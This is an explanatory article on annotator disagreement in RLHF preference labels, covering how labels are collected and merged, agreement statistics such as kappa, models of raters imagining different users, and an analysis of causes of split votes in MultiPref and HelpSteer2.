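# Annotator disagreement in preference labels and missing user context

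## How preference labels are collected and how agreement is measured

A preference label records one person's judgment about which of two responses to a prompt is better. The prompt and its two responses are called a preference pair, and the person who compares them is called a rater or annotator. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect thousands of these labels and train their models toward the responses that people favour, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most raters are paid contractors. They seldom wrote the prompt themselves, usually know nothing about the person who did, and often disagree with one another. Researchers have only partly established how much of this disagreement comes from not knowing the user.

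### From a comparison to a trained model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors first wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate. Then they ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI's customers had written about four fifths of those prompts, and contractors had written the rest. Each ranking yields one comparison for every pair of responses, so four responses give six comparisons and nine give thirty-six.

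An earlier OpenAI team tried scores from 1 to 10 instead of rankings, but gave them up. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that two good raters would often use the scale differently, and that raters' standards drifted as the model changed. Choosing the best of several texts avoids both problems.

The comparisons train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt with one response and returns a single score. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects scores to choices:

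P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all pairs.

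The formula can represent disagreement among raters. If 65 of 100 raters choose A and the network trains on all 100 labels, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.65/0.35), about 0.62, and the reward model predicts a 65% chance that a rater chooses A. But the gap doesn't record why the other 35 chose B.

In the last step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The assumptions raters made about users while comparing responses can therefore affect the responses given to people whose prompts no rater judged.

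### Merging several votes

Most InstructGPT comparisons were each labeled by only one contractor because of cost, so they cannot show whether annotators disagree. Other projects pay several people to judge each pair and then merge their labels. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which studies two datasets with several raters per pair, describes majority voting as the standard way to merge labels. One of those datasets, MultiPref, has about 10,000 preference pairs with four raters each. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models, used MultiPref's official majority labels and left out ties, which made up 26% of the individual annotations.

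A majority vote discards the margin, so a 3–1 vote produces the same label as a 4–0 vote, and the reward model trains on both as unanimous. When a pair has a unanimous label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' reward scores grows, so training on that pair does not keep the gap at 0.62 or any other modest value.

The other dataset, NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024), went further and removed contested cases. Wang and colleagues had at least three people rate each response on a five-point scale, added two more when the helpfulness scores were far apart, and kept the three ratings that agreed best. They and their vendor also dropped raters who consistently disagreed with others. The final dataset excludes about half of all annotations. Wang and colleagues tolerated gaps of up to two points because they acknowledged that some differences could come from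 individual preference and not from misunderstanding of the task.

For a companion dataset, raters compared the two responses directly on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for calling them equally good. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) averaged the three most similar judgments for each pair and rounded the result to a whole number. The team excluded pairs that rounded to zero, 22% of the samples, from the reward model's training. This rule excludes a pair with judgments of −1, −1 and 1, even though a majority vote would favor the first response.

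### What raters are told about the user

Nathan Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF that AI labs rarely publish their labelling instructions. OpenAI and NVIDIA have published some of theirs, and neither company gave raters a description of the user.

OpenAI asked its raters to do their best to infer what the prompt's author intended, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. The published excerpt of the instructions comes from the final evaluations, not from the collection of training data. Under these instructions, a helpful response follows the user's intention and answers the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded. Raters should not assume that "football" means American football, and should mark down rambling. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that raters consider "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant"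 who was trying to help them with the task. Raters then judge as if they were the user, and a nurse and an accountant will probably want different answers to a question about drug doses.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that raters could interpret a prompt differently from how the user meant it, and that raters could not see the context in which a response would appear. At one stage they had raters mark outputs as potentially harmful, but they stopped because this required too much guessing about how people would use the text. Raters labelled only about 8% of the reward model's prompts as ambiguous, so they seem to have found most tasks clear enough. But even when the task is clear, a rater may not know who the response is for. A child and a jeweller would want different answers to "Name some rare gems", one of the sample prompts.

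NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer2 often refer to the user. A response earns three points out of four for helpfulness if it is mainly aligned with "what the user was looking for", and raters must judge length against what a user would expect. But raters can learn about the user only from the conversation. They also rate complexity, on a scale from language a child can follow to the vocabulary of a lawyer or a doctor, and they can do so without knowing which level suits the user.

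For the direct comparisons, Wang and colleagues told raters to prioritize following instructions, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. Raters should prefer the better-formatted response if the prompt asks for no particular format, and the shorter one if the responses tie on everything else. In one worked example, two explanations of photosynthesis are both correct, and the longer one is rated slightly better for its formatting and additional facts. A student revising the night before an exam might well have preferred the shorter one. Rules like these in effect ask raters to judge for a standard user, which can make their ratings more consistent without making them better reflect what the person who asked would prefer.

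According to Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref raters chose which of two responses they preferred, or declared a tie, and marked a preference as significant or slight. *ResponseRank* adds that the dataset has separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the overall question is about the rater's own preference, which may differ from what the rater thinks the user would prefer.

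### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement, the simplest measure of inter-rater agreement, is the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) puts it at about 65% for choices between two responses, citing two 2023 evaluation projects, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench.

Whether 65% is good depends on what guessing would achieve. Kappa makes the correction:

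kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each pick A half the time. If their choices were unrelated, they would both pick A on a quarter of the pairs and both pick B on another quarter, so chance agreement is 50%. Observed agreement of 65% then gives a kappa of (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two raters would get about the same kappa if they always agreed on 30% of the pairs and each tossed a coin for the rest.

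Chance agreement depends on how often each rater picks each response. If two raters each pick A 80% of the time, perhaps because a stronger model wrote most of the A responses, independent choices would match on 68% of the pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Raw agreement of 65% would then give a kappa slightly below zero.

Agreement also depends on the number of options. Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to pick the best of four texts, so random answers would match only a quarter of the time. The kappas below are calculated from the formula, assuming that raters choose every option equally often and never declare a tie.

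| Who was compared | Options | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues with one another, positive story continuations | 4 | 62% | 0.49 |
| Ziegler and colleagues with one another, summaries | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| InstructGPT's training raters (Ouyang and colleagues) | 2 | 73% | 0.45 |
| Separate InstructGPT raters who produced no training data | 2 | 77% | 0.55 |
| Figure cited by Pitis and colleagues | 2 | 65% | 0.30 |

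The four-way figures are the lowest percentages in the table, but they reflect more agreement than the 73% among InstructGPT's training raters. In the four-way tasks, agreement fell to 38–46% in every pairing that included a hired rater.

Human disagreement also limits how accurately a reward model can predict preferences. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on labels from some of their raters and tested them on the others. The models predicted the new raters' choices 69.6% of the time, slightly below the rate at which the raters agreed with each other.

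For graded scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily. With quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between ratings, so a 0 against a 4 is penalized sixteen times as much as a 0 against a 1. A weighted kappa is therefore not directly comparable to the 0.30 above. For larger groups of raters, Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Fleiss' kappa when everyone labels every item and Krippendorff's alpha when they do not.

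A high kappa should be read with some caution, because filtering and strict instructions can both produce one. In the HelpSteer2 comparisons, discarding outlying judgments and contested pairs raised the weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.878, although no rater had changed their judgment. Kraus and Kroll describe researchers who pushed hard for agreement when classifying violence on television. They achieved it, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

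### Random error or different questions

Zhang and colleagues argue that standard pipelines treat a dissenting label as noise. On this view, each pair of responses has one true preference, raters sometimes miss it through haste or inattention, and more votes will recover it. Kraus and Kroll accept this view for tasks such as counting how often a name appears in a document, but they expect disagreement to carry information when a task requires people to draw on their own experience and beliefs.

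Doubts about treating annotator disagreement as noise go back to the early experiments. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that their summarisation task made "consistent labeling difficult for honest labelers (including the authors!)", and that averaging more labels would not remove all the practical difficulties. Pitis and colleagues quote the remark to support their argument that preference judgments are ambiguous when the user's identity and goals are unspecified. Ziegler and colleagues were describing a narrower problem, in which a rater had to choose among four summaries that each had some defect, such as inaccuracy or repetition, and decide which defect mattered most. They did not mention a missing user in that passage. Their remark shows that careful people who know the task well can still disagree, but it is weak evidence for any particular cause.

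Pitis and colleagues favour the explanation that raters disagree because they imagine different users. For example, the better reply to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking. If the prompt doesn't indicate who is asking, each rater has to assume, and two raters can choose opposite responses without either making an error.

Agreement figures do not show which of these accounts is right. If every pair has one right answer and each rater independently finds it 77% of the time, two raters will agree on about 65% of pairs. If instead nobody makes mistakes, but on each pair 77% of raters imagine a novice and 23% imagine an expert who needs the opposite response, two randomly chosen raters will also agree about 65% of the time, with the same kappa of 0.30.

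If raters disagree because some make mistakes, a majority vote raises the chance of a correct label from 77% with one rater to 87% with three and 92% with five. But if they disagree because they imagine different users, and most imagine a novice, adding raters only makes it more certain that the label suits a novice, and an expert who asks the question still gets the novice's answer.

Other evidence can distinguish the accounts. If raters err at random, they should sometimes reverse their own choices when they see the same pair again, and a description of the user should do little to help them. If raters imagine different users, they should mostly repeat their choices as long as each keeps imagining the same user, and they should agree more once they know who is asking.

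## How imagined users produce split votes

Pitis and colleagues built a small mathematical model of raters who imagine different users. It helps show when the raters' guesses about the user split a vote and when they make no difference.

### The intent-utility model

In this model, a user has an intent i, meaning what they want and why. The utility u(i, y) measures how well a response y serves that intent. The user's prompt conveys only part of the intent, so the rater infers the rest before choosing between two responses, y₁ and y₂. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each choice, using the difference in utility, u(i, y₁) − u(i, y₂), in place of the difference between two reward scores.

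Suppose a plain response to a question about drug doses is 1 point better for a novice, and a technical response is 5 points better for an expert. A rater who imagines a novice picks the plain response 73% of the time, while one who imagines an expert picks the technical response more than 99% of the time.

Raters may also have several possible users in mind, and Pitis and colleagues think they usually do. For the same mix of users, the majority label can depend on whether raters weigh everyone's needs or each picture one user. If 80% of the people who ask are novices, raters who weigh everyone's needs find the technical response better by 0.2 points on average (0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1), and 55% of them will choose it. If each rater pictures a single user, and 80% of them picture a novice, 59% will choose the plain response. Pitis and colleagues treat the weighted average as the ideal, whereas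 OpenAI's instruction to infer what the prompt's author intended seems closer to picturing one person.

In the weighted case, the 45% who dissent imagine the same possible users as the other 55%. Because those users have opposite needs, averaging over them leaves the two responses nearly tied, and small random influences decide each rater's vote. Missing context can therefore split a vote even among raters who agree completely about who might be asking.

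The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances and "non-basic" otherwise. Pitis and colleagues use this distinction to argue that many preference pairs, perhaps most, require non-basic judgments, because some further fact about the user could reverse the choice. The better answer to a technical question may depend on the user's education, and the better answer to an etiquette question may depend on where the user lives. In one of their constructed examples, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay about nutrition and history suits a nutrition class, while one about sales suits a business competition.

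Few judgments would meet Sen's standard if it were taken literally. For example, a teacher collecting common arithmetic mistakes might prefer a wrong answer that looks worse for everybody else. In practice, split votes depend on whether the users raters are likely to imagine would want opposite responses, and few raters will think of this teacher.

In this model, a label can also be wrong either because the rater was careless or because the rater imagined the wrong user. Pitis and colleagues prove a bound on a reward model's error that also applies to a rater. The rater's error in judging the gap between two responses is at most the error they would make for the true user, plus the difference between the gaps they would judge for the true user and for the imagined one. If an expert asked the drug question, the technical response is 5 points better. A rater who understands both groups perfectly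 but imagines a novice will judge it 1 point worse. The rater is off by 6 points, and comparing the responses more carefully would not reduce the error.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, gave a broader account. They define hidden context as any information that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. A response a has a utility u(a, z), where z stands for the hidden part. For a given z, the rater picks the response with the higher utility, or tosses a coin if the two are equal. The probability of choosing A over B then depends on how often each case comes up:

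P(A preferred to B) = P(u(A, z) > u(B, z)) + ½ P(u(A, z) = u(B, z))

The paper illustrates this with a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Low-income students benefit greatly from information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid they qualify for, while the high-income majority would rather read about something else. Income affects the students' feedback, but the reward model is never given their income.

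In that example the raters are the users, so each can judge from their own situation. A paid rater usually has to imagine the user's situation, and z can then stand for the imagined user. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't name this case, but they do list random error, varied preferences among raters, and raters who apply different criteria because they read the labelling instructions differently. All the randomness in the model comes from z, so explaining a split vote means specifying what z represents. Each row below produces a 77% vote for A.

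| Explanation | What z stands for | A case in which 77% choose A |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Noise in the rater's estimate of each response | A is better by just over 1 point, and each estimate has noise with a standard deviation of 1 |
| Personal taste | Who the rater is | 77% of raters like A's style better |
| Imagined users | The person the rater assumes is asking | 77% imagine a novice, who needs A |
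| Forced choice | Whether the rater sees any difference | 54% prefer A, and 46% see no difference and toss a coin |

A standard reward model trained on such labels ranks responses by their average win rate, or Borda count, whatever the hidden context z stands for. This generality makes theorems easier to prove, but it also means that finding hidden context in a dataset doesn't show whether the cause is missing information about the user or something else, such as the raters' mood.

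Imagined users also don't fit neatly into any one of the usual categories of causes. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) sort the sources into the data, the task and the rater, and note that these interact. A missing user involves all three, because the prompt leaves out who the user is, the instructions don't supply that information, and the rater's own experience probably affects whom they imagine.

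### Why one round of labels cannot separate the explanations

Let q be the probability that a rater gives the more common answer on a pair. Two raters agree if both give that answer or if both give the other one:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Setting agreement to 0.65 gives q = (1 + √0.30) / 2, or about 0.77, where 0.30 is the kappa for 65% agreement. For InstructGPT's training raters, who agreed 73% of the time, q is about 0.84.

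The other 23% could again come from mistakes or from raters who imagine a different user, but they could equally come from raters with the opposite taste.

Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help. As Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain, comparison data encode the probability that one response beats another for a given prompt, independent of what generated it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly how much this leaves open. They describe the raters' judgments of a pair with three quantities:

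- μ, the overall lean, which is the share choosing A minus the share choosing B;
- τ, the persistent disagreement, which is the variance between raters in their own average lean (+1 for a rater who would always choose A, −1 for one who would always choose B);
- α, the share of judgments in which the rater has no strict preference, for example because the responses seem tied.

Anonymous forced choices determine only μ. For a 77–23 vote, μ is 0.54, but the undecided share α can be anything from 0 to 0.46, and τ anything from 0 to about 0.71 − α. At the extremes, either all raters are equally erratic, or all are perfectly consistent and 23% always choose B. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test for telling two such cases apart from these labels alone will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Their proof assumes that undecided raters choose either response with equal probability,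 which is the most favorable case. If they lean toward one response by an unknown amount, even μ becomes uncertain.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives a simpler demonstration. Suppose half of all raters want technical responses and half want plain ones, equally strongly. Every pair then splits 50–50, as if everyone had tossed a coin. If each rater labels only one pair, even infinitely many raters would not reveal the two groups.

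Chidambaram and colleagues show that asking each rater to choose among three responses can reveal the camps, provided that the responses vary enough and that preferences are weighted sums of known features. Suppose two equal camps rank a plain, a middling and a technical response in opposite orders, with 2 points between neighboring responses. By the Bradley-Terry formula extended to three options, the plain and technical responses each get about 44% of the choices and the middling one gets 12%. Raters choosing at random would give each a third. OpenAI's rankings of four to nine responses contain this kind of information, but splitting them into separate, unlinked pairs loses it. Even a clear split would not show whether raters in the technical camp like technical writing themselves or are imagining expert users.

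The remedy for a split vote depends on its cause. Extra votes correct annotators' mistakes, personalisation accommodates stable differences in taste, and asking the user a question, such as "Are you a health professional?", supplies a missing fact.

### Tests that could separate them

Researchers could get evidence that a single round of labels lacks by asking raters for their reasons, showing them the same pair again, letting them accept both responses, or telling them who the user is. The table gives the predictions for the 77–23 vote if one explanation accounted for all the disagreement.

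| Explanation | Stated reasons | Same pair again | Both responses allowed | User described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Raters withdraw some on a second look | Raters repeat their choice 65% of the time | Little change | Little change |
| Personal taste | Refer to what the rater likes | Raters nearly always repeat it | Little change | Little change, and the same people dissent |
| Imagined users | Refer to different people or purposes | Raters repeat it if they imagine the same user | Some accept both because "it depends" | Agreement rises, and a different user can reverse the choice |
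| Forced choice | Weak, or "no real difference" | Raters repeat it 77% of the time if the same people are undecided | 46% accept both | Little change, unless the description favors one response |

The most direct way to test whether raters imagined different users is to ask for their reasons. A rater who writes "a beginner would get lost in the second one" has shown which kind of user they had in mind. Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, studied raters' explanations in a related task, natural language inference, where people judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found that raters often disagreed because they were judging the truth of different things. In about 13% of cases, raters gave the same label for different reasons, and a study that collects reasons only for split votes would miss these differences.

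Reasons can also help identify mistakes. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), raters explained their labels and later judged whether their own and other people's explanations were valid. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after raters checked themselves and to 0.69 after they checked one another. For preference pairs, the self-check seems safer, because peers who all imagine a novice user might reject a good reason from someone who imagined an expert.

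Showing raters the same pair twice measures how much of their disagreement is stable. Saravanan and colleagues show that disagreement between raters, minus a typical rater's disagreement with themselves, equals τ/2. If two raters disagree on 35% of pairs and a rater reverses 20% of their own choices, stable differences between raters account for 15 of the 35 percentage points. This assumes that raters judge the pair afresh the second time. A rater who remembers their first answer will look more consistent than they are, so Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, waited two weeks before repeating items. Separating stable from unstable disagreement on a single pair takes many labels. Saravanan and colleagues simulated 512 anonymous labels per pair, while MultiPref has four, so in practice researchers would have to average over a dataset.

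Abercrombie and colleagues proposed inferring the cause of disagreement from whether raters agree with one another and with their own earlier labels. If raters disagree with one another but not with themselves, the item is probably subjective. If they also disagree with themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling is poor. To validate this, two researchers classified items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but the categories did not explain the agreement rates. The researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task.

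Imagined users make the scheme even harder to apply. A rater who imagines a nurse on Monday and a worried parent two weeks later will reverse their choice and look careless, even if both judgments were sound. A rater who imagines the parent both times will seem to have a fixed taste. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge the second problem, noting that the persistent disagreement they find may reflect lasting values or hidden differences in how raters interpret the task.

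Letting raters accept both responses shows how many choices were forced. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish the answers a rater considers reasonable from the one the rater gives when only one is allowed. A rater comparing two responses may find A, B, or both reasonable, but can only answer A or B. They prove that forced choices therefore cannot recover how common each of these three judgments is, even if raters never make mistakes. Adding a "both are reasonable" option removes the problem.

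When undecided raters must still choose, the results depend on how they do it. In simulations for *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), choosing by coin toss did not push estimates of a person's values in any particular direction, but other habits distorted the estimates in ways that reflected the habit. For example, an undecided rater who always picks the longer response would appear to prefer long responses.

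A rater who answers "both" may mean that the two responses would serve anybody equally well, or that the better response depends on who is asking. Only the second meaning shows that the rater noticed the missing context, so a study of imagined users would need to offer the two answers as separate options.

A rater who always imagines a novice user can produce the same pattern of labels as one who prefers plain responses. Both repeat their choices and show the same tendency across many prompts. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports stable tendencies of this general kind in a case study, where they explained disagreement better than the ambiguity of individual items did. Describing the user can distinguish the two raters. If both are told that the user is an expert, only the one who was imagining a novice should switch to the technical response.

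If raters agree more often after reading a description of the user, that is weaker evidence than it may seem that missing context caused their disagreement, because the description can settle the choice by itself. Pitis and colleagues note the extreme case, where the added context names the preferred response. "The user wants a short answer" comes close to that when one response is short and the other long. Raters would agree after reading it even if their earlier disagreement had been entirely about taste.

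A better design would record whom each rater imagined before revealing the user, and would describe the user without stating what response the user wants. If imagined users fully explain the 77–23 split, the 23% who imagined an expert should switch when they learn that the user is a novice, and the 77% should keep their choice. If raters learn instead that the user is an expert, the 77% should switch.

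## What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues examined real split votes and tried to work out what caused each one. Earlier public preference datasets either had one rater per pair or were released with the votes already merged, so outsiders couldn't see who had dissented. With help from the creators of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues released the individual votes behind both datasets.

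### Two datasets with every vote

*ResponseRank* reports that each MultiPref pair has four raters, two with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two who are ordinary crowdworkers.

HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including the contested ones that NVIDIA left out of its release. Its raters scored each response separately, whereas MultiPref's raters marked a preference as slight or significant. To match MultiPref's labels, Zhang and colleagues subtracted one helpfulness score from the other and counted a gap of one point as slight and two or more as significant. According to Wang and colleagues, more than 95% of the prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users post their conversations, and NVIDIA's own models, from 2024 or earlier, wrote 86% of the responses.

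A pair counts as diverging if raters favoured opposite responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. A pair where raters only slightly preferred opposite responses doesn't count. The last two rows of the table cover the smaller sets of pairs that Zhang and colleagues held back for testing.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
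| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Test pairs where nobody opposed the majority's choice | 127 of 500 | 298 of 576 |
| Test pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 74 of 500 | 69 of 576 |

The HelpSteer2 kappa is about half the 0.791 that Wang and colleagues report for helpfulness scores in the published dataset, after all of NVIDIA's filtering.

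The selection rule excludes the closest calls, where chance might explain the disagreement, but still includes many pairs on which one side's preference was stronger than the other's. The test sets contain 178 diverging pairs from MultiPref and 147 from HelpSteer2. In more than half of these, at least one side had only a slight preference.

The gap between 39% and 24% is partly because four raters have more chances to split than three. If each rater independently chose the worse response just under 12% of the time, four raters would split on 39% of pairs and three on 31%. Random error could therefore produce the 39% by itself, so finding the real causes requires reading the pairs.

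### The ten causes

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they would agree on the causes. Because a pair can have several causes, the categories' shares add up to 161% for MultiPref and 162% for HelpSteer2, or about 1.6 causes per pair.

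The last column gives a judgement about whether raters would be likely to agree if they knew who was asking and why. Zhang and colleagues did not make this judgement.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Could knowing the user settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% | Plausibly |
| Verbosity | Whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% | Plausibly |
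| Format | How two regional styles of hot pot differ | 20% | 32% | Plausibly, but less often |
| Complexity | What "Schrödinger's cat" means | 10% | 10% | Plausibly |
| Aesthetic taste | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% | Partly |
| Refusal on safety grounds | Acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% | Partly |
| Refusal for lack of ability | An arithmetic problem in garbled spelling | 4% | 4% | Rarely |
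| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% | Partly |
| Two kinds of refusal | A question with a false premise about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% | Rarely |
| Errors in the responses | An algorithm for finding a generator of a mathematical group | 14% | 24% | No |

User context should help most with underspecified tasks. When two models were asked to pretend to be a server running PostgreSQL, a database program, one introduced itself in the first person as robust and scalable, and the other printed a database prompt and waited for a command. Someone practising database queries needs the second response, but someone writing a comic sketch may well want the first. With one more sentence of context from the user, most raters would probably agree.

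Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. The necklace question has a 53-word answer, that it depends on the recipient's taste, and a 356-word answer that covers six considerations. A shopper at the counter and someone planning an anniversary a month ahead could reasonably prefer different answers. But some raters may dislike long answers no matter who is asking.

Across HelpSteer2, the correlation between a response's verbosity and helpfulness scores is only 0.06. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that length had little influence on their raters. But the correlation could also be near zero if some raters rewarded length and others punished it. Verbosity accounts for 44% of the disputes, which suggests that at least some of them did.

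Disagreements about format are less closely tied to who the user is. One hot pot answer is a numbered list that compares the two styles on spiciness, broth and sauces, and the other has a section for each city. Some users might need one format or the other, such as a diner who has already chosen a city, but a rater couldn't tell from most facts about a person whether that person likes headings.

Raters can disagree about how complex a response should be even when the prompt tells them what the user knows. Zhang and colleagues define complexity by how much expertise a response assumes, so it seems like the clearest case of missing user context. In their example, though, the user asks about Schrödinger's cat and says that they overheard the term and aren't sure what it means. Every rater therefore knew that the user was a beginner, and the vote still split. One answer brings in the Copenhagen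 interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other sticks to the absurdity of the result. Raters may have imagined different beginners, such as a curious adult and a twelve-year-old, or they may have agreed about the beginner and disagreed about what a beginner can follow.

In the video game prompt, too, the user states a purpose, designing a game, and raters still disagreed about whether the model should help. Some may not have believed the user, or may have thought the purpose made no difference. Many disputes about refusals concern what an assistant should do, and raters can disagree about that even when they agree completely about who is asking. Disputes over safety refusals appeared only in the MultiPref sample, probably because some of MultiPref's prompts come from a dataset that Anthropic built to study harmful requests.

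Knowing that the "Jabberwocky" recipe was for a child's birthday card might rule out some responses, but two raters who both knew this could still prefer different poems.

Raters also disagree when responses contain errors. In the mathematical example, one response recommends Pollard's rho algorithm and the other recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes. Neither is a method for finding generators, and no fact about the user would change that. Raters split on such pairs because some miss a mistake that others catch, or because they disagree about how much it matters. Today's models make fewer mistakes than those of 2024, so errors probably cause a smaller share of disagreements now.

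User context could plausibly settle four of the causes, but the share of diverging pairs that involve at least one of them is uncertain because a pair can have several causes. For MultiPref, the share is at least 38%, if every pair with one of the other three causes also involves verbosity, and at most 88%, if no pair has two of the four causes. For HelpSteer2, it is between 44% and 100%. Of all pairs, diverging or not, the share is between 15% and 34% for MultiPref and between 11% and 24% for HelpSteer2. Context would not settle every one of these pairs, because some also contain errors or reflect differences in taste.

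### Do these causes point to imagined users?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from annotators' individual preferences rather than their errors. They say that factors such as complexity, verbosity and differing interpretations of the prompt influence more than 75% of it. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite the study as showing that fewer than 25% of the disputed cases are pure annotation error.

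That reading treats two kinds of error as one. Xu and colleagues define annotation errors as labels that people give for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness, misread instructions or a faulty interface. The error category in the study covers mistakes in the responses. None of the ten categories covers a rater who clicked the wrong button or skimmed one of the answers, and such slips can't be detected from the two responses. Almost any two responses differ in length or layout, so a researcher who looks for a cause afterwards can usually attribute the disagreement to one of those differences, even when the real cause was a tired rater.

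Still, carelessness probably doesn't explain most of these pairs. Raters had significant preferences on both sides in 74 of the 178 diverging MultiPref test pairs, and the examples mostly show differences that sensible people could weigh differently. So the study gives good reason to think that most clear disagreement isn't error, though the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as "fewer than 25%".

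The percentages are rough. In a sample of 50 pairs, a share of 38% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the difference between 14% and 24% for errors could easily be chance. The three labellers also agreed only moderately about the causes. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62.

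The evidence that raters disagree because they imagine different users is much weaker than the evidence that their disagreement isn't error. Nobody asked the raters whom they had in mind. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the texts, and they attributed disputes about style, which includes verbosity, format and complexity, to "an individual's tastes". They do describe complexity in terms of users with different backgrounds and goals, but complexity appears in only 10% of diverging pairs in each dataset. The texts can't show whether raters who disagreed about verbosity imagined different users, such as a hurried shopper and a careful planner, or just wanted different amounts of detail themselves. Raters can also disagree while finding both responses acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that for 79% of 107 prompts about life in Malaysia, at least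 two of three raters accepted more than one response.

MultiPref raters said which response they preferred, while HelpSteer2 raters had instructions to think about what the user was looking for. Style disputes were, if anything, more common in HelpSteer2, at 44% against 38% for verbosity and 32% against 20% for format. They should have been rarer there if they came mainly from raters' own tastes, so the result fits slightly better with the explanation that raters imagined different users. But the prompts, models and rating scales also differed, and raters who are told to think of the user may still rely on their own taste.

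The evidence from HelpSteer2's other ratings is similarly mixed. After filtering, Wang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.793 for correctness but only 0.548 for verbosity, which raters had to judge against what a user would expect. Missing context could explain part of that gap. But kappa was even lower for complexity (0.427) and coherence (0.428), which raters can judge without imagining a user. Some of the difference is probably statistical, because correctness scores varied much more than scores for the other three, and kappa tends to be low when nearly all ratings are close together.

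In MultiPref, two raters with graduate degrees and two crowdworkers judge each pair of responses. If the two groups often favoured different responses, background would be a likely cause, though that alone would not show whether the groups had different tastes or imagined different users.

Raters' own written reasons would be better evidence, and NVIDIA collected some for HelpSteer2's companion dataset. However, the sample justifications in the guidelines that Wang and colleagues published are about the texts. One explains a preference for an answer on renewable energy by citing its additional information about the transition away from fossil fuels, without mentioning who might want that information. Raters who follow these examples will write down which features they liked but not whom they were picturing.

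### Inventing a user for the rejected response

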